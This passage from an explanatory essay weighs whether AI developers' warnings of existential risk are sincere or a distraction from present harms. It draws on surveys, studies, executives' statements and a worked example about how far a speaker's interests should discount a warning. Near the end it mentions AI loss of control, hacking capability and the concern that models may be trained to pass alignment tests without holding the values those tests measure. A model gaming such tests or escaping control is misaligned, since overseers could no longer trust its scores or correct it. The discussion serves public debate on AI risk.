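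One result did suggest that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and the third study, which had more participants, found no such drop. Throughout, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

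This is good evidence against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about jobs or bias. But it measured opinions after a single reading, and people can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. Newspapers and regulators do have to choose, because their space and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

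Other research suggests that warning of extinction would be a poor way for a company to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from message tests that warnings about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to their work, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for campaigning or communications organisations, and they wrote before the warnings of 2026 reached a mass audience.

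Specialists also still appear to be paying attention to other problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, the full account of the survey of 272 researchers described earlier, reports the three risks that each of them worried about most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%.

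The summits provide a rough test of whether discussing extreme risk distracts governments from present harms. If it did, governments should have done more about those harms after they stopped discussing extreme risk. But the Paris statement, which left extreme risk out, set no binding rules on jobs, energy or anything else. Governments' unwillingness to regulate explains this better than distraction does.

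*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, rejects the general argument that warnings about extreme AI risks distract from current harms. It accepts, though, that a warning could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly played down current harms. The 2023 extinction statement was abstract and mostly about future systems, but it did not play down current harms. The 2026 warnings fit this description less well because many concern break-ins that have already happened.

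### Do they mean it?

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly of Meta, has "zero concerns" about extinction and considers Amodei "deluded". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he is wrong about AI but believes his own warnings. LeCun is therefore not accusing him of inventing the danger to sell AI, though many people count LeCun among the cynics.

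Amodei's concern is also much older than his company. Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, and other people worried about AI discussed how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. Also in 2017, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Altman wrote early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

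These records make it very unlikely that either man made up the danger for commercial reasons. Their companies could still use it for commercial reasons, since people can exploit a fear they sincerely hold.

Some people who gave warnings lost money or risked losing it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. He attacked both of his former employers and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions". This would have been an odd way to market the two companies. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed Burke to the company's own sacrifice, its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation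 for years.

Other actions by the companies are harder to reconcile with sincere warnings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report in which the Future of Life Institute found that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful. A company that believed its warnings might still weaken its commitments under pressure from rivals, as Anthropic says it did. Its belief in the danger would then protect the public less than one might hope.

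Researchers outside the companies share the concern. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. These answers are hard to explain by the companies' interests.

People with no stake at all are harder to find. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that want companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He finds that many of the twelve share board members and staff, and that much of their field grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in existential risk. One member, Guidelight, is run by Hedley, the adviser Amodei hired in 2017. People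 whose careers depend on the danger being taken seriously are not disinterested judges of it, though such ties do not make the evaluators wrong.

### What a speaker's interest changes

Nobody can tell from a developer's finances whether its model can help build a virus. But a speaker's interest in giving a warning does affect how much a listener should learn from the warning alone. That depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not.

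Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener initially thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. An independent researcher would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Because the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, hearing it triples the listener's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. A company that profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Its warning would raise the listener's initial estimate only to about 11%.

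The company's warning is nearly worthless as evidence here, but it does not make the danger less likely, as people mistakenly assume when they treat a motive as a refutation. The remaining 11% may also justify precautions. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to doomsday talk, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

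People who play down the risks also have an interest in AI's growth, so a listener who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his shares should be equally skeptical of their reassurances. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. LeCun has started an AI company, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Trump presides over an economy that AI has helped to grow.

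A statement that goes against the speaker's interests, such as Jakub Pachocki's admission about OpenAI's monitoring, deserves more weight. Readers need even less trust in the speaker when outsiders can check the claim, as they can with Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Accepting Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction depends on trusting his judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks most claims about loss of control are still closer to Hubinger's estimate. Companies do not yet make structured safety claims that others could verify or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a good score reflects a model's values or training that taught it to pass the test. She supports outside evaluators, but worries that people are talking about auditing companies' claims before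 there are any that an auditor could check.
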